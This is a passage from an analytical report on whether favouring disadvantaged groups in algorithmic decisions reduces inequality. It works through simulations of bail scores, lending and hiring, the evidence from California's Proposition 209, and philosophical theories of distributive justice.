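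Kasy and Abebe also write that inequality rises at each step from the preference to perfect prediction, both between and within racial groups. But the racial gap falls by half a day at the second step, because perfect prediction lengthens jail time by about 13 days in both groups. Perfect prediction does greatly increase the overall spread, and the interquartile range (the distance between the defendants a quarter and three quarters of the way up the distribution) more than doubles. But both measures of spread in the table cover all defendants together, so they don't show what happened within each race.

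Perfect prediction also raises average jail time by 13 days, although slightly fewer defendants have high scores. Presumably the estimates depend on the score itself, and perfect prediction moves every defendant to one end of the scale or the other, but Kasy and Abebe's description is too short to be sure.

The larger problem is that the method can isolate the effect of a score on jail time only if defendants with the same recorded features and different scores are alike in every other respect that affects jail time. Kasy and Abebe call this assumption strong, and it is probably false. A defendant with no job or fixed address may get a higher score and also be less able to raise bail. The causal forest would then attribute to the score some jail time that poverty caused. In slides from February 2021, Kasy and Abebe describe the assumption as "Not credible, but useful for illustration", and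 Kasy repeats both the table and the caveat in his lecture slides. The simulation is best read as an illustration of how someone could test the premise. It provides little evidence about whether a real court that adjusted its scores would get these results.

### A smaller gap with more inequality

In the simulation, the preference cuts the gap between the groups by 48% but the overall spread by only 4 or 5%. One measure can also rise while the other falls, as in an example with four people.

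Two people belong to the disadvantaged group and would have outcomes of 0 and 2 without help. Two belong to the advantaged group and would have 1 and 3. There is one place, which adds 1 to the outcome of whoever gets it.

| Who gets the place | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group | Between-group gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged person at 1 | 0 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 1.1875 |
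| Disadvantaged person at 2 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 1.6875 |
| Disadvantaged person at 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |

Moving the place from the advantaged person at 1 to the disadvantaged person at 2 cuts the gap between the group averages by two thirds, but increases the variance across individuals by more than 40%. A decision-maker who reported only group averages would call this a success, even though the place has moved from the second-poorest person to the second-richest.

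The welfare weights from the previous section explain the disagreement. If the statistic is the difference between group averages, a person's weight is

$$\frac{A}{E[A]} - \frac{1-A}{1-E[A]}$$

With groups of equal size, this weight is 2 for everyone in the disadvantaged group and −2 for everyone else, so a gain to the person at 2 counts as much as a gain to the person at 0. The weight for the variance, by contrast, depends on a person's outcome and not on their group.

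The variance also splits into two parts, one within the groups and one between them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid A)] + P(A=1)\,P(A=0)\cdot \text{gap}^2$$

When the place moves from the person at 1 to the person at 2, the between-group part falls from 0.5625 to 0.0625. The within-group part rises by twice as much, from 0.625 to 1.625.

The covariance formula from the previous section implies that moving a place from a person who would have a without it to a person who would have b without it changes the variance among n people by 2(b − a)/n. Overall inequality therefore falls if, without a place, the people who gain places would be worse off on average than the people who lose them.

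Favouring a disadvantaged group makes it more likely that the people who gain are worse off than the people who lose, but the usual way of applying a preference works against this. A university that lowers its cutoff for one group admits the applicants who were just below the old cutoff. They have the strongest applications among those previously refused, and if strong applications go with good schools and educated parents, they may be among the better-off members of their group. The advantaged applicants who lose their places have the weakest applications among those previously admitted, and may be among the poorer members of their group. The two sets of applicants can then be much closer in circumstances than the group averages suggest, and those who gain can even be better off than those who lose. Selecting on individual disadvantage would address this directly, though it has its own difficulties.

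### Loans that hurt the borrower

This report has so far assumed that a positive decision benefits the person who receives it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption. It models how a bank's lending rule changes a group's average credit score when borrowers start with different scores, gain points if they repay and lose points if they default.

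Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use figures that make the mechanism easy to see. Repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150, a ratio they share with Liu and colleagues. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. If ρ is the chance of repayment, a loan changes the borrower's score by an average of

$$75\rho - 150(1-\rho)$$

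and earns the bank an average of ρ − 5(1 − ρ).

| Chance of repayment | Average change in score | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.4 |
| 75% | +18.75 | −0.5 |
| 60% | −15 | −1.4 |

The bank breaks even on a loan with an 83% chance of repayment, and the borrower on one with a 67% chance. Loans between those two figures lose the bank money but help the borrower, so a preference that leads the bank to make them helps the disadvantaged group, as its supporters intend. Loans below 67% lower the group's average score. A bank that maximises profit does not make these loans, because its loss from a default, relative to its gain from a repayment, is larger than the borrower's. Liu and colleagues prove that under this condition profit maximisation cannot reduce a group's average score.

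Fairness rules can harm the disadvantaged group they are meant to help. Demographic parity requires a bank to lend to each group at the same rate. If the disadvantaged group is small, the bank will hardly change its profitable lending to the majority, and will comply by raising the minority's loan rate to something close to the majority's. Where many of the new borrowers are likely to default, the minority's average credit score ends up lower than if the bank had lent to none of its members. Equalising one kind of error rate, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, can cause the same harm. If the disadvantaged group is very unequal internally, this second rule may instead lead the bank to lend to fewer of its members than it would if it were only maximising profit. Neither rule is always safer for the group than the other.

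This argument concerns how large a preference should be, and it supports a moderate one. Liu and colleagues propose that the bank accept a limited loss of profit to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible. The resulting rule gives that group more loans than profit maximisation does, but stops before the loans start to do harm. They also consider a bank that systematically underestimates the group's scores. Such a bank lends the group too little to begin with, so a preference has more room to help.

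Their model covers one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) found that over many rounds, fairness constraints can either reduce disparities or worsen them, depending on what drives changes in people's qualifications and on how features differ between groups.

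Valdrighi and colleagues asked whether a preference could eventually benefit the bank too. They simulated 500,000 applicants using American credit-score data on Black and white borrowers, and compared two kinds of preference. One reduces the worse-off group's refusal rate without denying a loan to anyone who would otherwise get one. The other reduces the difference between the groups' refusal rates, which the bank can also do by refusing more white applicants.

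With the first kind, a small preference reduced the bank's later losses, because some of the extra borrowers repaid, their scores rose, and they returned as better customers. Lowering the cutoff for Black applicants from a score of about 655 to about 580 left the bank no worse off than if it had ignored fairness. With the second kind, the cutoff for white applicants, who were 88% of the population, rose from about 600 to 700 at some settings, and the bank's later losses were lowest with no preference. There was a similar contrast in the COMPAS simulation, where raising white defendants' scores produced most of the narrowing of the gap and all of the extra jail time.

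Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a preference can harm Black borrowers while improving the bank's measured performance. This can happen if scores fall after a default but never rise, and the bank measures its performance by how often its decisions are correct. The preference leads to more defaults among Black borrowers, which lower their scores. The bank then correctly refuses them, and its accuracy improves.

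One assumption in the main simulations favours lending. A refusal lowers the applicant's score by 50 points, whereas Liu and colleagues assume it has no effect. With this penalty, a loan is better for applicants on average than a refusal if their chance of repaying exceeds 44%. Without it, the threshold is 67%. The assumed effect of a refusal therefore matters as much as that of a default. In all these models, the changes in score are assumptions. The data contain actual scores and repayment rates but do not show how a loan affected anyone.

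### Incentives and stereotypes

A preference may also change how people behave before the decision. In a classic 1993 paper, the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed that affirmative action may eliminate negative stereotypes, but that it may also lead employers to lower their standards for the disadvantaged group. The lower standards then weaken members' reasons to acquire skills, which keeps the stereotype accurate.

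An example loosely based on their model shows how both can happen. Applicants take a test with three possible results. Among qualified applicants, 30% pass clearly and 70% get an unclear result. Among unqualified applicants, 40% get an unclear result and 60% fail clearly. The employer gains 1 from hiring a qualified applicant and loses 1 from hiring an unqualified one. A job is worth 10 to everyone, and the cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly between 0 and 10 in each group. The share of a group that becomes qualified therefore equals the amount by which qualifying raises a member's chance of getting a job.

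Suppose the employer trusts the advantaged group and hires everyone in it except the clear failures. Qualifying then raises an applicant's chance of a job from 40% to 100%, so 60% of the group qualify. Of every 100 applicants, 58 have unclear results and 42 of those are qualified, so the employer is right to hire them. The employer distrusts the disadvantaged group and hires only its clear passes. Qualifying then raises the chance of a job from 0 to 30%, so 30% qualify. Of every 100 applicants, 49 have unclear results and only 21 of those are qualified, so the employer is right to refuse them. The employer's beliefs about both groups are true, but it hires 76% of the advantaged group and 9% of the disadvantaged group, even though the groups are equally able.

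Now a rule requires the employer to hire the same share of each group, and the disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of all applicants. As in the lending model, the employer loses less by raising the small group's hiring rate than by cutting the large group's, so it raises the disadvantaged group's rate to 76%. At first it can do this only by hiring many people who clearly failed, which gives those who do not qualify a better chance of a job. If each new cohort responds to the standard that the last one faced, the share who qualify climbs from 30% towards 40% and no further. At that point, out of every 100 disadvantaged applicants, the employer hires all 40 who qualify, the 24 unqualified ones with unclear results, and 12 of the 36 who failed.

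The gap in jobs has gone, and the group is more qualified than before. But it remains less qualified than the advantaged group, and the rule itself now holds it back. The effect of ending the rule depends on how much a bad recruit costs the employer. Now, 28 out of 52 applicants with unclear results are qualified. If a bad recruit costs 1, the employer will keep hiring these applicants, the next cohort will have a stronger reason to qualify, and the qualified share of the group will rise to 60%. If a bad recruit costs 1.5, the employer will return to hiring only clear passes, and the share will fall back to 30%.

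The stereotype objection is therefore mostly about how long a preference should last. A model by Hu and Chen, cited by Liu and colleagues, gives theoretical support for a temporary preference. In the model, demographic parity in a temporary labour market leads to an equitable long-run equilibrium in the permanent labour market.

Preferences can also weaken firms' incentives. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reports a 2022 result by Fu and colleagues in which requiring equal impact on groups makes firms invest less in accurate prediction. This can leave everyone worse off, including the group the rule was meant to protect. In a hiring model in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, people's beliefs lead to behaviour that confirms them (a self-confirming equilibrium), and the usual fairness rules do not prevent the unequal relations that result.

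Kasy and Abebe's calculations leave out all these effects. Kasy's simplifying assumption about other people's decisions fails here, because applicants look at how the employer treats others when deciding whether to qualify. An auditor who followed Kasy and Abebe's method would see the immediate rise in hiring but miss the later rise or fall in skills.

### When people stand between the score and the outcome

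A preference may also have little effect. Narayanan's doubts about fairness measures apply to preferences too, because judges and officials often decide how to act on a score. He cites research on Kentucky, where introducing risk assessment in bail decisions benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did.

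In a hypothetical example, 80% of white defendants live in rural counties and 80% of Black defendants live in urban ones. If release rates rise by 10 percentage points in rural counties and 2 in urban ones, they rise by 8.4 points for white defendants and 3.6 for Black defendants. No adjustment for race within the algorithm caused this difference, and auditing the algorithm alone would not reveal it.

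Narayanan also describes judges who overrule risk scores because they consider young defendants less culpable, and officials who alter the inputs to get a result they think just. The COMPAS simulation leaves out such responses, since it assumes that a score of 4 has the same effect after the adjustment as before. A judge who knew that Black defendants' scores had come down by a point could mentally add it back, while one who approved of the adjustment might be more lenient than the new score indicated.

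The objection is weaker for a lender whose software approves loans without human review, or a university that admits everyone above a cutoff. In these cases the decision rule determines who gets the loan or place, but still not how much they benefit from it.

### What happened after California banned preferences

University admissions offer better evidence than any of these models, because California ended a real preference and researchers could track applicants into the workforce. Proposition 209 banned race-based affirmative action at the state's public universities from 1998. *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) linked records of everyone who applied to the University of California between 1994 and 2002 to their later education and wages.

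His main method is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in minority applicants' results after the ban and subtracts the change in other applicants' results over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. What remains is the effect of the ban, if the two groups' results would have changed by the same amount without it. "Minority" here means Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants, whom the university counted as underrepresented.

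After the ban, minority applicants moved into lower-quality colleges. Bleemer found that they became less likely to earn a degree, overall and in science and engineering, with the largest fall among those with weaker academic records. Their average wages in their twenties and thirties also fell, mainly because of a decline among Hispanic applicants. These findings contradict the mismatch hypothesis, which predicts that the ban would help minority applicants because preferences place them in universities where they struggle. According to a fact sheet from the Civil Rights Project at UCLA, which cites a 2020 version of the study, about 800 fewer minority students enrolled at the university each year, and minority applicants later earned about 5% less a year.

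The ban also deterred thousands of qualified minority students from applying to the university. This incentive effect is the opposite of the one in the stereotype example, where the preference gave people less reason to make an effort. But applying takes much less effort than acquiring skills, so the finding does not refute Coate and Loury's mechanism.

In *Affirmative action and university fit*, the economist Peter Arcidiacono and colleagues present contrary evidence from the same university. They report that minority graduation rates rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban, and they attribute 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 percentage points, to less-prepared students going to campuses that were better at graduating them.

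The two findings are compatible, because graduation rates can rise when fewer people are admitted. Suppose a campus has 60 well-prepared students, 80% of whom will graduate, and 40 less-prepared students, 50% of whom will. Its graduation rate is 68%. If it stops admitting half of the less-prepared students, the rate rises to 72.5%, although no student's chances of graduating have improved. Bleemer's study of all applicants includes the people who were turned away, so it better shows how the preference affected the group as a whole. Better sorting may still have helped some students, but by his estimates other losses outweighed that benefit.

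Narrowing the gap between groups could still have greatly harmed the applicants who lost places. Bleemer estimated that harm by looking at applicants close to admission cutoffs and at how much each institution adds to its students' later results. The published version of his study (2022) suggests that minority applicants' net gains in education and wages exceeded the net losses of white and Asian applicants at the margin. If that is right, the preference narrowed the gap mainly by helping the worse-off group, unlike the adjustment in the COMPAS simulation. A place was also worth more, on average, to the people who got it through the preference than to those who would otherwise have had it. Models that fix the benefit of a place at one unit exclude this possibility.

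The study provides good evidence that this preference reduced inequality between groups, though it is less informative about overall inequality. The effect on degrees was largest for applicants with weaker records, which suggests that the benefits were not confined to the most successful minority applicants. But University of California applicants are already better placed than the many Californians who never apply to any university. Some of those who gained would have earned more than the state average even without the preference. Raising their wages further narrows the gap between groups but widens the gap between these people and the lowest earners.

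## Why reducing inequality would be a demand of justice

California's preference appears to have narrowed the gap between groups, but it may have done little for the people who are worst off. Whether it made the state more just depends on what is wrong with inequality. Some philosophers object to any difference in how well people's lives go. Some care only about those who have least, and others object to inequality because of its causes or its effects on society. On several of these views, badly off individuals have a claim to help, but a disadvantaged group has no claim of its own.

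We can compare the views using the four people from the previous section. Ana and Ben belong to the disadvantaged group and have outcomes of 0 and 2. Carl and Dee belong to the advantaged group and have outcomes of 1 and 3. All four apply for a job that they would do equally well, and that adds 1 to the outcome of whoever gets it.

| Who gets the job | Change in outcome | Rise in the square root of the outcome | People with at least 1 | People with at least 2 | People with at least 3 |
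|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (disadvantaged) | 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben (disadvantaged) | 2 to 3 | 0.32 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Carl (advantaged) | 1 to 2 | 0.41 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Dee (advantaged) | 3 to 4 | 0.27 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Ana is the easy case, because she is the worst off of the four and belongs to the disadvantaged group. The choice between Ben and Carl is harder. Ben's group is worse off on average, but Carl is worse off than Ben, so the choice depends on whether priority goes to the disadvantaged group or to badly off individuals.

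### Equality and levelling down

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians believe we should aim for equality for some other moral reason, such as everyone's right to an equal share.

A telic egalitarian would choose Ana first, and Carl before Ben, because on this view the inequality that matters is between people, not group averages. Those people may include everyone who ever lives, even Inca peasants, which Parfit thought was a natural view for telic egalitarians. Ben may be rich by that standard, and helping him could then make things worse.

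Parfit raised the Levelling Down Objection against telic egalitarians, who believe that inequality is bad in itself. If they are right, the disappearance of inequality must be good in one respect, however it comes about. Blinding everyone who can see would end the inequality between the sighted and the blind without helping anyone who is blind. Telic egalitarians needn't recommend this, since they can value well-being too, but they must admit that it would be better in one way. Parfit thought that many people would find even this impossible to believe.

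Fairness methods for algorithms level down in practice. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that most of the field treats fairness as shrinking gaps between groups while preserving accuracy, and that many methods do this by making groups worse off. One of their examples is cancer screening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test finds 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another, and its developers cannot raise the lower figure. They can still equalise the rates by missing more cancers in the better-served group. Doctors would then miss 20 of every 100 cancers in that group instead of 10, and nobody in the other group would gain. The extra jail time for white defendants in the COMPAS simulation was the same kind of loss.

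Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell instead propose "levelling up", which means setting a minimum rate for every group. If a hospital must find at least 85% of cancers in each group, missing more cancers in the better-served group doesn't help it comply.

One egalitarian reply to Parfit is that equality is only one value among several. In Parfit's own example, someone who values both equality and well-being will probably prefer a world with half the people at 199 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 150, but will probably prefer 150 for everyone if the 199 falls to 101. Such a person can say that levelling down always makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012) answered that this isn't enough, because a theory can be right about which outcomes are better overall and still be implausible about which facts make them better.

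Another reply accepts that levelling down is good in one respect. Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that egalitarians can resist the objection without seriously revising their view. The objection gets much of its force from the idea that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. Ordinary beliefs about desert conflict with that idea. Many people think it is bad if a torturer has a long, happy retirement, even if his unhappiness would benefit no one.

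Deontic egalitarians can avoid the objection by saying that the worse off have a claim to rise to the level of others, and no claim that others come down. But they may see no injustice in an inequality that arises without wrongdoing, as when, in Parfit's example, a gust of wind unequally scatters resources that people were about to share out equally. In Kasy and Abebe's affirmative-action example, members of the advantaged group start one unit ahead for no stated reason. A deontic egalitarian may be unable to call that gap unjust without knowing how it arose, whereas a telic egalitarian does not need to know.

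### Priority to the worse off, and enough for everyone

Parfit described an alternative, the Priority View, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. His main illustration comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines a parent with one healthy child and one child with a painful disability. In Parfit's figures for how well off each child would be, moving to the city leaves the healthy child at 20 and the disabled child at 10, while moving to the suburbs leaves them at 25 and 9. A parent who chooses the city puts a gain of 1 for the disabled child ahead of a gain of 5 for the healthy one.

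On the Priority View, a benefit to Ana is important because she is badly off, even if nobody has more than she does. Parfit compares the badly off to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down. Equality has no value in itself on this view, so there is nothing good about levelling down.

The square roots in the table express one version of the view, corresponding to Kasy and Abebe's Y^γ with γ at one half. Ana's gain counts for 1.00, Carl's for 0.41 and Ben's for 0.32, so Carl comes before Ben. Group membership matters only as evidence of how badly off a person is. Ben would come before Carl if the job were worth enough to him. If it added 1.5 to his outcome instead of 1, for example, his gain would count for 0.46. Bleemer's estimates suggest that minority applicants admitted to university through the preference gained more from their places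 than the applicants they displaced would have.

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that giving priority to the worse off can do much to justify rules that favour disadvantaged groups. Many badly off people belong to no such group. The very worst off rarely come close to qualifying for the jobs in question, and an employer might help them more by giving them the money that a preference would cost.

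Sufficientarians believe that what matters is whether people have enough, and that inequality above that level is not unjust. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) repeats an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but eight could survive if they got five each.

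Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, criticises both equality and priority. He objects that the Priority View can favour small benefits for people already well off over substantial benefits for others. Under the square-root version, for example, if 201 people at a level of 10,000 each gain 1, their gains together outweigh Ana's rise from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks the 201 people already have enough can disregard their gains.

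In the hiring case, a sufficientarian's choice depends on how much is enough. If it is 1, only hiring Ana brings anyone up to that level. If it is 2, Carl should get the job. If it is 3 and the aim is to bring as many people as possible up to that level, Ben should get the job, even ahead of Ana. But he would get it only because he is just below that level, not because of the group he belongs to. If all four already have enough, as candidates for a senior management post might, a sufficientarian has no reason to prefer any of them.

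### Opportunity, luck and Rawls's principles

Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that people did not choose. Parfit develops this view through a series of cases. If manna falls on some people and not on others, those who get more have only been lucky. The same seems true of farmers who work no harder than others but have better soil. People do not choose their native talents either, and some do not even choose their capacity for effort. Egalitarians disagree about which of these inequalities are unjust, but most see no injustice in inequalities that result purely from choice.

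A luck egalitarian therefore has to know why Carl has less than Ben. If Carl turned down a good career because he preferred leisure, having less gives him little claim to the job. If he grew up in poverty and Ben did not, his claim may be stronger.

Effort is hard to observe, and circumstances affect it. The economist John Roemer proposed comparing people who hold the same rank within their own groups. Ben and Dee are each the better off of the two people in their group, but Ben has 2 and Dee has 3. Ana and Carl are the worse off, and Ana has 0 while Carl has 1. By this measure, the groups' circumstances left Ben one unit worse off than Dee and Carl one unit better off than Ana, so Ben has a claim to the job and Carl has none. If Ben gets it, he ends up level with Dee. Equality of opportunity can therefore support a preference for a group even if the person who benefits is better off than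 the person who loses out.

This result depends on how finely one divides people into groups. Carl may rank low among advantaged people in general but high among those with poor parents, and then he has a complaint too. As the groups get smaller, a preference for the group becomes a preference for individuals. Reuben Binns, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), argues that individual and group fairness need not conflict in principle, because egalitarian aims can motivate both. He attributes the apparent conflict to applying fairness measures without asking what causes the unfairness in a given setting.

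John Rawls's second principle of justice allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to everyone's advantage and attached to positions open to all. Rawls interpreted the first condition as the difference principle, which requires making the least advantaged as well off as possible, and the second as fair equality of opportunity, under which people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Fair equality of opportunity takes priority where the two conflict.

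Suppose Ben is as talented and willing as Dee, but went to a worse school and so earns less. That violates fair equality of opportunity, but the obvious remedy is better schools. It is less clear that Ben should get preference in hiring twenty years later. Hertweck and colleagues point out that Rawls's theory is an ideal theory, which assumes, for instance, that everyone follows the rules. It gives limited guidance on how to compensate people whose schools didn't follow them.

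The difference principle gives different answers depending on who counts as the least advantaged. If the least advantaged are the group with the lowest average, hiring Ben raises that average from 1 to 1.5, while hiring Carl does not raise it. But hiring Ana raises it by as much as hiring Ben, although she needs the job far more. If the least advantaged are individuals, the principle favours hiring Ana. If the choice is only between Ben and Carl, it favours neither, because the lowest outcome stays at 0 either way. Rawls mostly wrote about representative members of social classes, which gives some support to comparing groups. Whether he meant his principles to bind a single employer is a separate question.

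### Equal standing and patterned inequality

*It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* takes its idea of relational equality from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that egalitarian justice aims to end oppression and create a community of equals. Anderson also criticises theories that have the state judge what people deserve. A luck egalitarian bank, for example, might have to ask Carl whether his poverty was his own fault, which would fail to treat him as an equal.

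A relational egalitarian could favour Ben for a senior job if people see his group as fit only for menial work. Seeing him do the job well might weaken that belief, whereas hiring Carl would not. But getting a job does not guarantee equal standing at work. In the hiring model of *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, a firm offers a worker low wages because it believes other firms will also treat the worker badly. This can happen even when the worker is as skilled as better-paid colleagues and the firm bears no ill will.

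A preference can also leave the sources of disadvantage in place. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, describes Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company has driven up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent. The company responds to public pressure by offering low-interest loans, which an algorithm allocates under a fairness rule, and Mandy gets the maximum amount. She will probably still be unable to afford to live in the city, and she will have a large debt. Following the political theorist Iris Marion Young, Kasirzadeh calls this kind of problem structural injustice, and argues that favouring people like Mandy does not solve it. The story is a good reason not to rely on preferences alone, but it is a weaker argument against favouring disadvantaged people for secure jobs, because a job would not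 leave Mandy in debt.

Eidelson gives the most direct argument for favouring a group. He calls an inequality patterned if members of a recognisable social group are disproportionately among the worse off, and he argues that the pattern itself causes great harm. It sustains self-confirming stereotypes like those in Coate and Loury's model. Where neighbourhoods and friendships are divided by race, one person's unemployment also reduces other people's chances, because they lose a contact or a source of help. Stigma then makes the wider public less sympathetic, which Eidelson illustrates by contrasting American responses to the crack epidemic in Black communities and the opioid epidemic in white ones. A society with just as much inequality, but in which race did not predict poverty, would avoid these harms.

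Accurate selection on merit perpetuates inequality, because past disadvantage leaves people less qualified. Imperfect prediction makes this worse, since capable people from disadvantaged groups tend to look less promising in advance. Both effects appear in the earlier example of 200 applicants, where the disadvantaged group made up half of the applicants, 40% of those who would have succeeded in the job, and 25% of those hired.

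Eidelson's argument favours Ben over Carl because Ben's success would weaken a harmful pattern and Carl's would not. Eidelson accepts that people like Carl may be as badly off as those who get help, or worse off. His argument does not depend on history, since he thinks the reason to help would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently. It does depend on results, so if relaxed lending criteria led to many foreclosures among Black borrowers, as some of the lending models in the previous section suggest they could, it would favour the stricter criteria. He describes the reasons to avoid perpetuating racial inequality as urgent, and thinks they justify departing from merit, or at least questioning an employer's choice of criteria. This is a strong reason of justice, but it does not by itself require any particular preference.

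### Where the inequality came from

Other arguments appeal to how people became disadvantaged. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whose papers include *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that people have a duty not to compound earlier injustices. As Eidelson explains her account, a decision-maker compounds an injustice when they treat it, or its effects, as a reason for a decision that adds to the harm the victim has suffered from it. Suppose that a history of child abuse predicts reoffending, and a state uses it to decide which prisoners to release early. A prisoner who is denied early release because they were abused as a child then suffers again because of the abuse.

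An action must meet both conditions to compound an injustice. A trader who opens a shop near a rival weakened by a robbery makes the effects of the robbery worse, but compounds the injustice only if the robbery, or the trouble it caused, was a reason for opening there. Hellman thinks the use of large data sets may compound more injustice than was possible before, because more decisions now rest on more facts about people's pasts.

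Hellman's duty protects individuals, and group membership is only evidence that someone has suffered an injustice. Among the 200 applicants, the advantaged group had 40 more strong files than the disadvantaged group. If unjust schooling caused the whole difference, 40 of the 80 disadvantaged applicants with weak files would otherwise have had strong ones. Refusing all 80 would then compound an injustice in about half the cases, and since the employer cannot tell which, it has a reason to favour the group. But the duty also protects an advantaged applicant whose file is weak because of abuse at home, and it gives the employer no reason to favour a disadvantaged applicant whose file is weak for reasons that involve no injustice.

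Eidelson replies that the cause of a weakness often makes no moral difference. Suppose the state gives prisoners a personality test that predicts violence, and one prisoner does badly because of childhood abuse. The state would use the same test in a world without child abuse, so it is not exploiting the abuse. Eidelson thinks it owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are equally badly off, dangerous and responsible for their circumstances. He grants that using a history of abuse directly can seem wrong, but he thinks this is because it may suggest that the state finds the abuse acceptable.

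Hellman stands by her view and suggests that she and Eidelson may have different intuitions. Eidelson's reply is persuasive about criteria that would matter in any society, as many predictive criteria would. But his own account does not easily explain why a victim of injustice would have a personal complaint. If an employer rejects Ana because of what an abusive school did to her, her complaint is about herself, not about the pattern of inequality in society.

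The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related view from Lazar and Stone. They think a predictive model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. On this view, people who use such a model reinforce unjust structures, especially if its inaccuracy results from past injustice. Developers therefore have a duty to improve the model, though doing so may not involve favouring anyone.

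Repair for past wrongs is a different aim from reducing inequality. If somebody stole from Ben's family, he has a claim to compensation even if he is now richer than Carl and paying him would make society less equal. A bank must likewise repay its wealthy depositors. Repair can therefore support favouring Ben without appeal to equality, but only if he suffered the wrong himself or inherited a claim from those who did. Eidelson mentions a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice in America. She belongs to the disadvantaged group but has little or no claim to repair for the wrongs done to it there.

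A job is also not an obvious form of compensation. In a passage that Eidelson cites, Anderson observes that lump-sum payments to every member of a disadvantaged group, or to its poorest members, would do more for rough compensatory justice than affirmative action. A hiring preference compensates people close to the cutoff and leaves out those whom injustice harmed most. The case for a preference as repair is stronger when the wrong was exclusion from the same kind of position. If a university turned away members of a group for generations, offering places to their children comes closer to returning what it withheld.

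### How departures from justice are spread

Most theories of distributive justice concern individuals, whereas most fairness tests compare groups. Hertweck and colleagues propose a way to connect the two. A theory of justice describes how benefits should be shared among people, but no real system achieves that exactly, so some people get less than they should. In their view, algorithmic fairness is about whether these departures from the just distribution fall unfairly on some groups.

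Hertweck and colleagues imagine six people who earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. Three belong to a marginalised group, and both groups are about equally talented and motivated. In one version, the marginalised workers earn 20, 40 and 60 euros. In the other, they earn 10, 20 and 30. The lowest wage and overall inequality are the same in both versions, but in the second, every marginalised worker earns less than every other worker. Hertweck and colleagues argue that someone who cares about the worst off and about structural injustice should prefer the first version.

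Hertweck and colleagues warn against simply replacing individuals with group averages. If the aim is for everyone to have enough to survive, a group's average can be above what survival requires even though 95% of its members are starving, provided the other 5% are rich enough. They would instead compare the share of each group that falls below that level.

In the hiring case, suppose that enough is 1. Half of the disadvantaged group and none of the advantaged group then fall short. Hiring Ana would remove the shortfall. Hiring Ben would raise his group's average by as much but leave Ana's shortfall as it was. This approach therefore supports a preference only for the members of the disadvantaged group who fall short, rather than for the whole group. Requiring equal shortfalls would also permit levelling down, since pushing Carl below 1 would equalise the groups too. Hertweck and colleagues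 recognise this problem and consider Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell's solution, which here would mean ensuring that a minimum share of every group has enough.

Hertweck and colleagues' framework does not settle which distribution is just. Kasy and Abebe measure how unequal outcomes are, whereas Hertweck and colleagues first ask what outcomes people should have. If the answer is whatever they can earn in a free market, an employer could follow the framework and still leave very large inequalities untouched.

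### Entitlement and desert

The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the search for the best distribution because, as Parfit summarises him, most goods are not there to be distributed, but already belong to people with particular claims to them. On Nozick's view, whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about. If an employer acquired its money fairly and Dee freely accepts its offer, neither has wronged Ana, however little she has. He added that free choices upset any pattern of distribution. Even if everyone started with equal shares, some people would soon get rich by selling what others wanted to buy, and the state could keep shares equal only by interfering constantly.

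On this view, the employer may hire Ben to reduce inequality, but justice gives it no reason to. It may equally hire Dee or its owner's nephew. However, Nozick's theory also includes a principle for rectifying past injustice, because holdings that began with theft or force are not legitimate. Slavery and the seizure of land are injustices by this standard, so a consistent follower of Nozick may have to support large payments to put them right.

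Parfit replies that manna does not become your property just because it fell on you. People acquire claims under the rules of an existing system, but those claims cannot settle what the rules should be. If a society could justify different rules, such as rules giving employers less freedom over whom to hire, Nozick would need to show why people already have rights that those rules would violate.

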